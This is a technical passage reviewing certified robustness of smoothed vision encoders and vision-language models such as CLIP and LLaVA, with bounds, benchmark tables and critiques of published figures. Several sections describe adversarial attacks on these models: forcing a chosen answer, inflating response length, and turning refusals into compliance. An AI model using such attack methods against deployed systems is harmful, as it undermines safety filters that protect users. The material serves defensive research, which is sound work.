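Cosine distance would weaken the bound further, because it satisfies the triangle inequality only approximately. Kumar and Goldstein also certify the angle between two features, which satisfies the inequality exactly.

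Their main demonstration used a face detector. For budgets from 0.1 to 0.5, with σ set to half the budget, the median certificate over 50 photographs guaranteed that the attacked and clean boxes overlap by at least 80%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Up to half of the photographs may have had weaker guarantees.

Unlike the bounds for averages, Center Smoothing's bound depends on how tightly the noisy outputs for each input cluster. Kumar and Goldstein compared it with Adva Wolf's 2019 bound for averaged outputs, which is the same as RetrievalGuard's for features of length 1. On networks that compress and reconstruct small images, Center Smoothing gave smaller bounds at every budget tested. But Wolf's bound grows with the largest possible output length, which is 28 for the 784-pixel images in one test, so it was at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have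 with features of length 1.

For unit-length features at σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, Center Smoothing gives a tighter bound than RetrievalGuard's 0.395 only if R is below 0.20, or below 0.13 with the practical factor of 3. If the averaged feature has length 0.85, the root-mean-square distance of the noisy features from it is √(1 − 0.85²), or 0.53, so Center Smoothing would probably give a weaker bound.

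### Adding the noise inside the network

The certificates above require running every noisy copy through the whole encoder. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) run the encoder once on the clean input, then pass noisy copies of the resulting feature through the rest of the classifier. Randomized smoothing then gives a certified radius in feature space. To convert this to a radius in input space, they need to know how much the encoder can stretch a perturbation.

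The encoder uses orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of their input, and an activation called GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups. This design ensures that the encoder never increases the distance between two inputs, so a radius of 0.5 in feature space is also valid for the image.

The encoder can shrink distances, although Zeng and colleagues state that it preserves them exactly. GroupSort maps both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (1, 2), which reduces the distance between them to zero. The certificate still holds because it only requires that distances do not grow.

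On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, making half of the network's blocks orthogonal cut certification time from 12.7 to 7.8 seconds per image and reduced the average certified radius from 0.564 to 0.533. Accuracy without noise fell from 93.2% to 86.9%, and making more blocks orthogonal reduced it further.

This certificate applies to the predicted class because the averaging happens after the feature is computed. The feature has a separate guarantee that requires no sampling, under which a perturbation of length 0.25 moves it by at most 0.25. This bound isn't comparable with 0.395 because these features don't have length 1. The method also requires training an encoder with special layers, so it cannot protect an existing encoder such as CLIP.

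### Comparing the bounds on one example

A bound on the distance between f̂(x′) and f̂(x) also limits the angle between f̂(x′) and the unsmoothed f(x), if the defender knows the angle between f̂(x) and f(x). This limit can be compared with the theorem of Xia and colleagues. The figures below are new calculations from the published bounds and do not appear in any of the papers.

We set σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25 and use the earlier example, in which f̂(x) has length 0.85 and an inner product of 0.8 with f(x).

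1. The cosine between f̂(x) and f(x) is 0.941, which is an angle of 19.8°.
2. The attack moves the smoothed feature by at most 0.399. A shift of that size turns a vector of length 0.85 by at most arcsin(0.399/0.85), or 28.0°.
3. In the worst case the angles add up to 47.7°, so the cosine between f̂(x′) and f(x) is at least about 0.67.

Xia and colleagues' theorem follows from the general result that Cohen and colleagues credit to two later papers. With f(x) as the fixed reference, the noise-similarity score is an average of values between 0 and 1, so Φ⁻¹ of the score falls by at most ε/σ when an attacker moves the input by ε. Converting the lowered score back into a similarity gives the feature cosine bound:

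2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ ) − 1

This is a lower bound on the inner product. When it is positive, it also holds for the cosine similarity, because the smoothed feature has length at most 1. In the example S(x) is 0.9, and the bound is 0.566. It is weaker here than the bound from adding angles because it allows for the attacked feature having length 1. Even with no attack, it would give 0.8, while the true cosine is 0.94.

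The order can reverse. The table uses RetrievalGuard's slightly smaller shift, which raises the example's result from 0.67 to 0.68. All rows have σ = 0.5.

| Length of f̂(x) | Inner product with f(x) | Budget ε | Cosine bound from adding angles | Cosine bound of Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
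| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

When f̂(x) has length 0.95, the noisy features agree closely but point about 33° away from the clean feature. Adding angles therefore starts from a large offset, while allowing for a length of 1 weakens the theorem's bound only slightly. At the larger budget, adding angles assumes that the attack turns the smoothed feature directly away from f(x) by the largest possible angle. The theorem bounds the similarity to f(x) directly, and that similarity can't fall as fast as adding angles assumes.

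Both bounds are valid, so a defender who has the clean image can report the larger. Adding angles requires estimating the length of f̂(x) as well as its inner product with f(x), and a real certificate would have to allow for sampling error in both estimates.

### Which input the defender has

In a deployed system, the defender receives x′ and usually doesn't have x. A bound between smoothed outputs still applies because it is symmetric. At σ = 0.5, any two inputs within 0.25 of each other have smoothed features within 0.395 of each other, whichever one is clean. If f̂(x′) has length 0.85 and the attacker stayed within the 0.25 budget, the defender knows that the cosine similarity between f̂(x′) and the unseen f̂(x) is at least 0.89.

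The same reasoning applies to decisions. If the certified radius at x′ is larger than the budget, the clean image would have the same nearest prototype. Center Smoothing also works from x′. R may differ from its value at x, but the bound still covers the distance between the two centres. The prototypes and gallery images must be clean, which is easier to arrange because the defender chooses them in advance.

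The theorem of Xia and colleagues requires the noise-similarity score at the clean input x and the feature f(x). They apply it to benchmarks, where both are available. If a deployed system computes the score at x′ instead, the theorem still holds, but its reference becomes f(x′), the undefended feature of an input that an attacker may have altered. It then guarantees that smoothed features near x′, including f̂(x), resemble f(x′), but not that f̂(x′) resembles f(x).

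More sampling can't fix this without a further assumption about the encoder. Changing the value of f at x alone leaves every Gaussian average unchanged, so the encoder's outputs on noisy copies of x′ guarantee nothing about f(x). The bound of 0.67 has the same limitation, because it depends on the angle between f̂(x) and f(x), which the defender has to measure at the clean image.

Because the bound compares two smoothed outputs, it does not show that smoothing kept the feature useful. For example, a useless encoder that returns the same vector for every input has a shift of zero. Kumar and Goldstein therefore report the distance between the original and smoothed outputs separately, as the smoothing error. A defender can measure this error on clean images before deployment, but the result is an estimate for typical inputs, not a guarantee for a particular one.

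## Feature certificates and label certificates

A feature certificate limits how far the output of a smoothed encoder can move. Ordinary randomized smoothing guarantees a class but doesn't limit how far the features move. A feature certificate can also protect a prediction, but only if the guaranteed similarity exceeds a threshold, often close to 1, that is set by the rival answers.

### A fixed class with a moving feature

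Take an encoder that depends only on the first input coordinate, x₁:

f(x) = (1, sign(x₁)) / √2

Here sign(x₁) is 1 for positive x₁ and −1 for negative x₁, so the encoder has two possible outputs, which are perpendicular. Suppose a classifier returns class A whenever the first feature coordinate is positive. That coordinate is always 0.71, so the classifier returns A for every noisy copy of every input. The exact certified radius is therefore infinite, and the radius certified from 100,000 sampled copies is about 3.8σ.

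The smoothed feature does change. Averaging over the noise replaces sign(x₁) with 2Φ(x₁/σ) − 1, which is 0.683 at x₁ = σ and −0.683 at x₁ = −σ. Suppose the clean input has x₁ = σ, so the clean reference is (1, 1)/√2. An attacker who moves x₁ to −σ lowers the cosine similarity between the smoothed feature and this reference from about 0.98 to 0.19. This perturbation has length 2σ, which is well inside the label certificate.

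Giving the second coordinate more weight makes the drop larger. With f(x) = (0.1, 0.995 · sign(x₁)), the classifier still always returns A, but the same perturbation lowers the similarity from almost 1 to −0.97. The votes alone therefore cannot give a useful lower bound on feature similarity.

The feature certificate handles the original example correctly. The feature cosine bound is again

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ ) − 1

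where S(x) is the noise-similarity score. In the example S(x) is 0.92, and at ε = 2σ the bound is −0.45, safely below the true value of 0.19. The certificate guarantees a similarity of at least 0.5 up to a perturbation length of 0.74σ, and the similarity actually reaches 0.5 at 1.34σ.

An attack can also change the label while barely changing the feature. In the earlier example with three feature coordinates, a label attack changed the class, but the feature kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the clean one. A certified similarity of 0.5, the level at which Xia and colleagues count a feature as protected, would not have ruled out that attack.

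### How much similarity a ranking needs

Suppose a system compares an image's feature with a fixed list of texts and returns the most similar one. Let z = f(x) be the clean feature, t_y the text it retrieves and t_k a rival, all represented as unit vectors. Let a_y be the similarity between z and t_y, a_k the similarity between z and t_k, and ρ the similarity between the two texts.

The ranking of the two texts changes where a feature is equally similar to both. These features form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to t_y − t_k. The distance from z to the plane is

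(a_y − a_k) / ‖t_y − t_k‖ = (a_y − a_k) / √(2(1 − ρ))

Because z has length 1, this distance is also the sine of the angle between z and the plane. The cosine of the same angle is the threshold that Xia and colleagues derive:

γ = √( 1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

Any feature whose cosine similarity to z exceeds γ lies on the same side of the plane as z, so it still ranks t_y above t_k. The feature's length doesn't matter, because rescaling a vector does not change its angle to either text. To keep t_y as the top result, the system must use the largest γ over all rivals t_k.

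Setting the feature cosine bound equal to that largest γ and solving for ε gives the certified radius:

R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) )

Within this radius, the smoothed feature of the attacked image retrieves the same text as the unsmoothed feature of the clean image.

For realistic captions, the threshold can be very high. Suppose the retrieved text has similarity 0.30 to the image, a rival text has 0.25, and the two texts have similarity 0.8. The fraction under the root is 0.05²/0.4 = 0.00625, so γ is about 0.997 and the clean feature is only 4.5° from the boundary. S(x) must exceed about 0.998 for the certificate to cover any perturbation, and a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.5 requires an S(x) of about 0.9997.

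Part of this difficulty comes from the certificate, not the encoder. The theorem penalizes the encoder for ordinary scatter among the noisy features, so a certificate can fail at radius zero even when the smoothed feature ranks the texts correctly.

Korzh and colleagues' certificate for speaker recognition avoids this by following only the direction t_y − t_k. Suppose S(x) is 0.99 and the smoothed feature favours the right text by 0.045. At σ = 0.5, the threshold method certifies nothing, while the directional method gives a radius of about 0.045. That radius is tiny, but the directional method gives a positive one whenever the smoothed feature ranks the texts correctly. The threshold method does better when the noisy features barely differ from the clean one, since its radius grows without limit as S(x) approaches 1.

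Xia and colleagues also bound the similarity to a single target. If the attacked feature has cosine similarity c to the clean one, and the clean feature has similarity a to the target, the attacked feature's similarity to the target lies between

c·a − √((1 − c²)(1 − a²)) and c·a + √((1 − c²)(1 − a²))

The lower and upper ends of the range correspond to turning the feature directly away from the target and directly towards it. With a = 0.30 and c = 0.95, the range is −0.01 to 0.58. Even a feature certificate of 0.95 would allow an attack to remove all of the image's similarity to its caption.

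### Caption retrieval on COCO

Xia and colleagues tested the radius formula on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, using its standard test split of 5,000 images. They kept the encoders and text features fixed and trained no classifier for the task. The encoders had the denoiser and mapper attached. These are the shares of images, in percent, for which the top result was correct and certified:

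| Encoder | σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0 | Radius 0.125 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.125 | 56.1 | 51.9 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | 0.25 | 56.1 | 45.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 56.1 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.125 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 16.3 → 16.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.50 | 67.7 | 43.9 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

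The last cell in the SigLIP 2 row for σ = 0.25 also gives the share at radius 0.375, to show how flat the curve is there.

Certified accuracy falls most at small radii. With CLIP at σ = 0.25, fewer than half of the results that are correct at radius 0 are still certified at radius 0.125. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the captions, many of which overlap in meaning, so the closest wrong caption is often just across the boundary. Adding more noise does not help, because it lowers S(x), which reduces the certified radius by more than the larger σ increases it.

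The figures at larger radii are hard to reconcile with a separate test in which Xia and colleagues computed the feature cosine bound for 2,500 ImageNet photographs. A retrieval can be certified at radius 0.50 only if the feature cosine bound at that radius exceeds γ, which is usually close to 1 on COCO. But at σ = 0.25, with the same CLIP encoder and added module, essentially none of those photographs had a bound above 0.5 at that radius. For both results to hold, the COCO photographs would have to be far more stable under noise than photographs from the classes on which the module was trained.

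One comparison within the COCO results also looks wrong. The certified share for the top five should be at least as large as the share for first place, because a correct caption that is certain to stay first is also certain to stay in the top five. With CLIP at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.125, the reported shares are 17.3% for the top five and 19.6% for first place. Until the underlying scores are available, it is safer to conclude that retrieval certificates are weak and that their exact sizes are uncertain.

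### ImageNet classification with a trained head

The ImageNet results are much higher, but the task was easier because Xia and colleagues tested only 50 of the 1,000 classes, the same 50 on which they had trained the denoiser and mapper. The classification head on top of the encoder is a single trained layer that maps the image feature to a unit vector and compares it with one learned prototype per class. Training the head required labels, unlike training the denoiser and mapper.

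The baseline was ordinary randomized smoothing, with a separate classifier trained on noisy images. Both methods used the same encoders, added module and noise level, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives certified accuracies in percent at σ = 0.5:

| Encoder | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Feature smoothing | 86.7 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
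| CLIP | Randomized smoothing | 86.8 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 53.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Feature smoothing | 91.3 | 85.6 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 64.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Randomized smoothing | 91.3 | 86.2 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 67.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | Feature smoothing | 86.4 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 57.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | Randomized smoothing | 86.4 | 76.6 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 54.5 |

The two methods perform almost equally well, with feature smoothing slightly ahead for EVA-CLIP at the larger radii. The baseline's figures are not comparable to the 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported at radius 0.5, because their classifier chose among all 1,000 classes.

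These radii are also larger than the ones for the features themselves. For CLIP with the module, the average radius was 0.82 for the class, while the separate test of the features gave 0.455 for keeping the similarity to the clean feature above 0.5. Because this certificate guarantees the class through the similarity, the class radius for a given S(x) is larger only if γ is below 0.5. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a feature can move a long way without crossing a class boundary, which is true in general but cannot explain a larger certificate here.

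With 50 classes, γ is rarely that low. A threshold below 0.5 means that the clean vector is more than 60° from every boundary around its class, and at most three classes can have regions that wide without overlapping. If the 50 prototypes are spread as evenly as possible, each pair has a cosine similarity of −1/49. Even a clean vector that coincides with its own prototype then has

γ = √(1 − 25/49) ≈ 0.70

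With the scores measured on CLIP's own embeddings, this threshold would give an average class radius of about 0.27, a third of the reported value.

The likely explanation is that the two experiments measured S(x) on different vectors. The feature experiment used CLIP's image embedding, while the class experiment presumably used the output of the trained head, which can discard much of the variation that noise causes. Xia and colleagues do not state this, though they describe smoothing the deepest features before the decision. If so, the ImageNet certificates apply to the output of one 50-class head and do not show that the general-purpose embedding is stable.

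For evenly spread prototypes, (1 + γ)/2 is about 0.85, and Φ⁻¹(0.85) is about 1.04. A certified radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 adds 2 to that, so S(x) must be at least Φ(3.04), or about 0.9988. Only 0.8% of the CLIP embeddings scored above even 0.985, which is more evidence that the class results used other vectors.

A certificate requires a lower confidence bound on S(x), not just its sampled average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, subtracts about 0.019 from an average of 10,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. Even a sampled average of 1 then gives a bound of only 0.981 and a radius of about 0.52. The tightest possible bound that assumes nothing about the distribution would be 0.9993 for the same average, enough for a radius of 1.08. A Chernoff bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's for averages near 1, but certifying a radius of 1.0 with it would require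 a sampled average of about 0.9998.

The reported 50% for CLIP at radius 1.0 would therefore require half of the test images to have almost identical head outputs on all their noisy copies. According to Xia and colleagues, the baseline's radius comes from a lower confidence bound, while the feature method's comes from the score. If the score was the plain sampled average, the 50% is an estimate of what unlimited sampling would certify, and the comparison is biased in favour of feature smoothing. Randomized smoothing needs only a true vote share of 97.7% at this radius, which about 98.2% of 10,000 votes would establish.

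### Certificates for generated text

Both kinds of class certificate rely on a fixed list of answers. A language model that describes an image has no such list, and each word it generates affects the words that follow. No simple plane separates the features that lead to one description from those that lead to another. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction certificates, which cover decisions based on cosine similarity, may not extend to open-ended generation.

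Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, avoid the problem by turning the text into a class before they certify it. A second model, the oracle, groups the responses, because two noisy copies of an input rarely produce exactly the same words and treating every distinct sentence as its own class would be useless. The oracle can label each response harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted actions, or decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

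For the last case the procedure works as follows:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the image many times, keep the question fixed, and generate a response to each copy.
2. Ask the oracle whether each response is equivalent to an earlier one. If so, add a vote to that answer; otherwise start a new group.
3. Return the answer with the most votes, and convert a lower confidence bound on its share into a radius, as in ordinary randomized smoothing.

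The oracle can make mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and the oracle flips each one to the other at the same rate e. If the true share of the winning class is p, the share that the oracle reports is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Solving for p gives p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e). With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944, so correcting for the errors raises the radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.64 to 0.80. Symmetric errors pull the reported share towards one half, and Seferis and colleagues prove that the uncorrected q is a lower bound on p for any e below 0.5.

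The correction requires the exact error rate. If e is only known to be at most 0.05, using 0.05 could overstate p. The correction also requires the oracle to have the same error rate on harmful and harmless responses. If 45% of responses are harmless, and the oracle mistakes a tenth of the harmful ones for harmless but never the reverse, it labels 50.5% of responses harmless. With enough samples, the system could then certify "harmless" although most responses are harmful. The certificate would still be correct about the oracle's majority verdict.

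Seferis and colleagues asked LLaVA 1.6 to respond to harmful requests accompanied by an image, and used another language model, Gemma 2, as the oracle. They wanted to certify that no small change to the image would turn a refusal into compliance. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. With 100 copies, the radius was about half as large and took 2.8 seconds to compute on four GPUs. For some requests, LLaVA mostly complied under noise, so there was no refusal to certify.

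Unlike a feature certificate, this certificate covers the whole path from image to verdict. However, it requires a complete response for each noisy copy and applies to only one question at a time. It also guarantees only the category of the response, so a harmless answer could change in every factual detail without violating the guarantee.

Seferis and colleagues' method assumes that only the image changes. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a safety filter against simultaneous changes to image and text. They add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace tokens (words or parts of words) in the text. Simply combining separate certificates for the image and text does not work, because an attack can stay within each limit and still succeed through the combined effect of the changes.

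Their tests used image-text pairs whose parts were each safe alone but unsafe together. On about 100 examples, the average certified image radius was 3.99 when only the image could change and 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token. These radii are large partly because the filter flags an input when the estimated probability of an unsafe verdict exceeds 0.0046%, rather than requiring a majority vote. A single unsafe verdict among 10,000 noisy copies is therefore enough to flag it. This low threshold makes a correct warning hard to suppress, but it can also cause false alarms. The certified output is again a class, safe or unsafe, and not free text.

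### Harm without a large change in the embedding

Recent evidence suggests that harmful outputs do not always require a large movement of the image embedding, which makes a feature certificate less useful for generated text. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, studied inputs that waste computing time by making a model produce excessively long responses. The average cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings of the altered and original images ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across five models and two sets of photographs.

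Ni and colleagues' own method also alters the text prompt, so its effect can't be attributed to the image alone. The earlier image-only methods they tested give cleaner evidence: the similarities were in the same range, and the responses were often several times their normal length.

None of this contradicts the theorem of Xia and colleagues. The embeddings were not smoothed, and CLIP was not necessarily the encoder inside the model under attack. The attack's ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 also allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 12 on a 224 by 224 colour image, far larger than any certified feature radius. But the finding limits how useful the certified property is, because an image with a similarity of 0.95 would satisfy a guarantee of 0.5, or even 0.9, and could still cause the unwanted behaviour.

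### One summary vector and many image tokens

Part of the reason may be that the language model does not take the embedding as input. A vision transformer such as CLIP's divides an image into square patches and produces a token (here, a feature vector) for each patch, plus a class token that summarizes the whole image. The large CLIP encoder produces 256 patch tokens from a 224 by 224 image. Classification and retrieval use the class token, while LLaVA and similar models use the patch tokens.

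The summary vector cannot determine the 256 patch tokens. If it were the average of those tokens, swapping the ones from the left and right halves of a picture would not change the summary, but the language model would receive a different arrangement. CLIP combines the tokens in a more complicated way, but many different grids can still produce nearly the same summary.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VEAttack* that an attack on the class token moves the patch tokens much less than a direct attack would. They estimate that the ratio of the two shifts is at most about 3/√n for n patch tokens, or 0.19 for 256. This estimate assumes that both attacks move their own targets equally far, but the measurements at several attack budgets also showed that the patch tokens moved much less when the attack targeted the class token. An evaluation that attacks only the class token can therefore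 make a multimodal model look safer than it is.

The theorem of Xia and colleagues could cover the tokens directly, since it holds for any feature of length 1. A defender could join all 256 tokens into one long vector, rescale it to length 1 and compute S(x) for it. But a single similarity for the whole grid can hide local damage. If all the tokens have the same length, the grid's cosine similarity is the average of the tokens' cosine similarities. A guarantee of 0.95 would then allow 12 tokens to turn by 90 degrees while the other 244 stayed unchanged, and 12 tokens may be enough to cover a small object or a line of text.

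A separate certificate for each token would prevent this. The defender could estimate all 256 scores from the same noisy copies, using a stricter confidence level for each so that all the guarantees hold at once. The radius for the grid would then be the smallest radius certified for any token.

Even a certificate on the encoder's output tokens would bound only the input to the next component, which in the simplest version of LLaVA is a matrix. Mei and colleagues point out that if the matrix's smallest singular value is positive, a change in the tokens cannot disappear at this step. A defender would need the largest singular value, which limits how much the matrix can amplify a change. The language model that follows has no comparable limit, so a small certified change in its input can still lead to a different response.

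## Measured attacks inside and beyond the certified radius

Xia and colleagues tested their smoothed encoders with two kinds of attack. One reduces the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the attacked image and the clean feature, which is the similarity their theorem bounds. The other makes an image's features match those of a chosen target, to change LLaVA's answer. The perturbations were much larger than any the theorem can certify, so the results measure how well these particular attacks worked but don't test the guarantee.

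### Attacking the certified similarity

The direct attack minimizes the cosine similarity between the attacked image's smoothed feature and the clean reference. A feature survives if the similarity stays above 0.5. For CLIP at σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 4, 98.8% of features survived ordinary projected gradient descent, but only 58.2% survived a version with an adaptive step size. At a budget of 8, 5.4% survived the adaptive version. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 4 spread evenly would change each coordinate by about 2.6 intensity levels.

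The two attacks had the same objective and budget, so the 40-point gap comes from the optimizer. The shares move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test images and a sampling error of about four points. That is far too small to explain the gap. Ordinary projected gradient descent alone would have made the encoder look almost unbreakable at this budget.

Adaptive-step attacks usually begin with large steps. When progress stalls, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far. Large steps help the attacker cross the permitted region, and small ones average out random errors in the gradient. An attack with a badly chosen fixed step size can do poorly at both.

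Xia and colleagues do not report the number of steps, restarts or noise draws, or whether the attacker averaged gradients over several draws, all of which affect the strength of an attack on a noisy model. Changing the step rule removed 40 points, so more draws or restarts might well remove more. The 58.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of features that are robust at this budget, and the true share may be much lower.

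### Why the attack and the certificate are so far apart

For CLIP, Xia and colleagues' certificate guarantees a similarity above 0.5 for 37.2% of images at a budget of 0.5, so the true share of robust images at that budget is at least 37.2%. The 58.2% that survived attack at a budget of 4 is only an upper bound on the share that is robust at that budget, which could be zero. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the encoder is much more robust than the theorem can prove.

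The theorem could not have certified anything at a budget of 4. Guaranteeing a similarity of 0.5 at this distance with σ = 0.5 would require a noise-similarity score S(x) within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest certifiable radius is about 1.26, even if every noisy feature equals the clean one. At a budget of 0.5, the same guarantee requires a score of 0.953, or a mean cosine similarity of 0.906.

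Some of the gap probably arises because the certificate covers the worst case, an encoder whose features change as abruptly as the smoothing noise allows in exactly the direction of the attack. A real encoder's features may change more gradually, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* assumes for classifiers.

A weak attack would also widen the gap by overstating the survival rate, and the difference between the two optimizers suggests that this happened. Running stronger attacks at budgets between 0.5 and 4 would separate the causes. If the survival rate at 0.5 fell close to 37.2%, the certificate would be nearly tight for these images, but if it stayed near 100% under every attack, a loose certificate would be the likelier explanation.

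Attacks inside the certified radius can also reveal software errors. If an attacker finds a perturbation of length 0.4 that breaks a feature certified to 0.5, either the certificate failed by chance, which has a small probability, or the implementation is wrong. Common implementation errors include certifying one layer but deploying another, and forgetting to rescale the features to length 1.

### Why the classes survived when the features did not

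Xia and colleagues also measured CLIP's classification accuracy on images from the feature attack. At a budget of 16, almost no features kept a similarity above 0.5, but accuracy stayed near 86%, about the same as without an attack. The attacker was not trying to change the class, so this result does not show that CLIP resists attacks on classification.

If the trained layer of the 50-class classifier is linear, its prediction depends on at most 49 directions in the embedding, one for the difference between each other class and a fixed reference class. The embeddings of CLIP's base-size models have 512 coordinates, so the feature can move in at least 463 directions without affecting the predicted class. An attack that only maximizes the angle from the clean feature does not specifically target the directions that do affect it.

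A simple model shows how far an attack can move the feature without changing the predicted class. The prototypes are assumed to be perpendicular unit vectors in the embedding, and the correct class leads each of its 49 rivals by 0.5 in cosine similarity. The attack turns the feature until its cosine similarity to the clean one is 0.4, an angle of 66°, but the direction of the turn is random. The average lead shrinks to 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 from the random part. The chance that any rival overtakes the correct class is about 1%.

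An attacker who aims for a rival class needs to move the feature much less, because the nearest class boundary in the same model is 21° from the clean feature. The feature attack turned features by more than 60°, so an attacker can clearly move them far enough, though moving them in the required direction might be harder.

Real attacks do not move features in random directions, and feature attacks on undefended models often change the class, so completely flat accuracy at a budget of 16 is a little surprising. The trained layer may have learned to ignore the directions most sensitive to noise, which could also be the ones this attack exploits. The 86% accuracy was measured under an attack that targets features rather than labels, and a label attack at the same budget could produce a much lower figure.

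### Matching a target's features in LLaVA

The multimodal tests used AttackVLM, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, all of which make the attacked image's features match those of a target. In the classification test, Xia and colleagues gave LLaVA 1.5 a numbered list of ten animal classes plus "shark" and asked it to reply with a single number. None of the 500 photographs showed a shark, and the attacker tried to make LLaVA choose "shark" for every one.

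The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, with an additional FOA-Attack test at 32/255. The smoothed versions used σ = 0.25 and included the denoiser and mapper. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Encoder | No attack | AttackVLM | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | FOA-Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| FARE | 93.4 | 25.8 | 55.4 | 24.8 | 10.4 |
| TeCoA | 88.2 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 29.0 | 12.0 |
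| Smoothed original | 89.8 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 35.2 |
| Smoothed FARE | 91.8 | 68.0 | 75.6 | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| Smoothed TeCoA | 86.8 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 32.0 |

At 16/255, the smoothed original encoder lost at most five points to any of the attacks. LLaVA answered "shark" for 0.2% of the images, compared with about 80% for the unprotected encoder. FARE and TeCoA, which trained against attacks of up to 4/255, did much worse at four times that budget. (For M-Attack, the paper's text gives the smoothed original's accuracy as 89.8%, but its table has 84.8%.)

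Smoothing itself provided most of the protection against the target. Without the denoiser or mapper, accuracy under the three attacks was between 66% and 70%, and LLaVA chose the target at most 1% of the time. The denoiser and mapper mainly recovered accuracy lost to the noise.

At 32/255, however, the smoothed original encoder fell to 35.2%, and adding smoothing to FARE gave the best result, 48.4%. With the smoothed original encoder, LLaVA gave the attacker's answer, "shark", for 24.2% of the images and other wrong answers for about 41%. An evaluation that reported only how often the attack produced its target answer would miss these other errors. The first version of the paper gives the same figures for 32/255 but used a larger diffusion model as its main denoiser, so the results at the two budgets may not come from exactly the same module.

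Feature similarity was a poor guide to accuracy across encoders. Under FOA-Attack at 16/255, the average similarity between clean and attacked features was 0.63 for TeCoA and 0.60 for the smoothed original encoder, but accuracy was 29% with TeCoA and 87% with the smoothed original. LLaVA was trained on the original encoder's features, not TeCoA's.

The first version of the paper also reports captioning and question-answering results with the diffusion denoiser. On 100 images under FOA-Attack, a language model judged 87% of the smoothed model's captions close enough to the clean caption, compared with 1% for the original encoder, 19% for FARE and 21% for TeCoA. The gains were smaller for question answering, where accuracy under the same attack was 43% with smoothing, 22% without it and 32% for FARE.

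In the question-answering test, the attacker's target was the option "None of the above", but the prompt told LLaVA to choose that option if the visual information was unclear. An attack could therefore succeed by making the image unreadable, without matching the target.

### How far these attacks lie outside the certificate

LLaVA 1.5 normally takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which have 338,688 coordinates in three colours. If an attack changes every coordinate by the full 16/255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

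√338,688 × 16/255 ≈ 582 × 0.0627 ≈ 36.5

A perturbation's L2 length can be at most about 36.5 when each coordinate can change by up to 16/255, and about 73 when the limit is 32/255. Attacks that step by the sign of the gradient push many coordinates to the limit, so their actual lengths are probably not far below these maximums. The average certified radius for CLIP's features was 0.455, about one-eightieth of the maximum length at 16/255.

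The accuracies in the table are therefore empirical gains, like those of FARE and TeCoA, and no feature certificate supports them. Tuning a defence for certified robustness may not improve its empirical robustness, or vice versa. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) reports a major mismatch between the settings that give smoothed classifiers high certified robustness and those that defeat black-box attacks while preserving accuracy.

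At σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector on such an image has length about 145, four times that of the longest attack at 16/255. But the noise is spread over hundreds of thousands of directions. Its component along the attack has a standard deviation of only 0.25, and the attack is up to 146 times as long as that. An encoder sensitive to this one direction could therefore tell clean and attacked images apart almost perfectly, even with the noise added. If the defence works at this distance, it is because the real encoder and denoiser respond weakly to the perturbations the attacker found.

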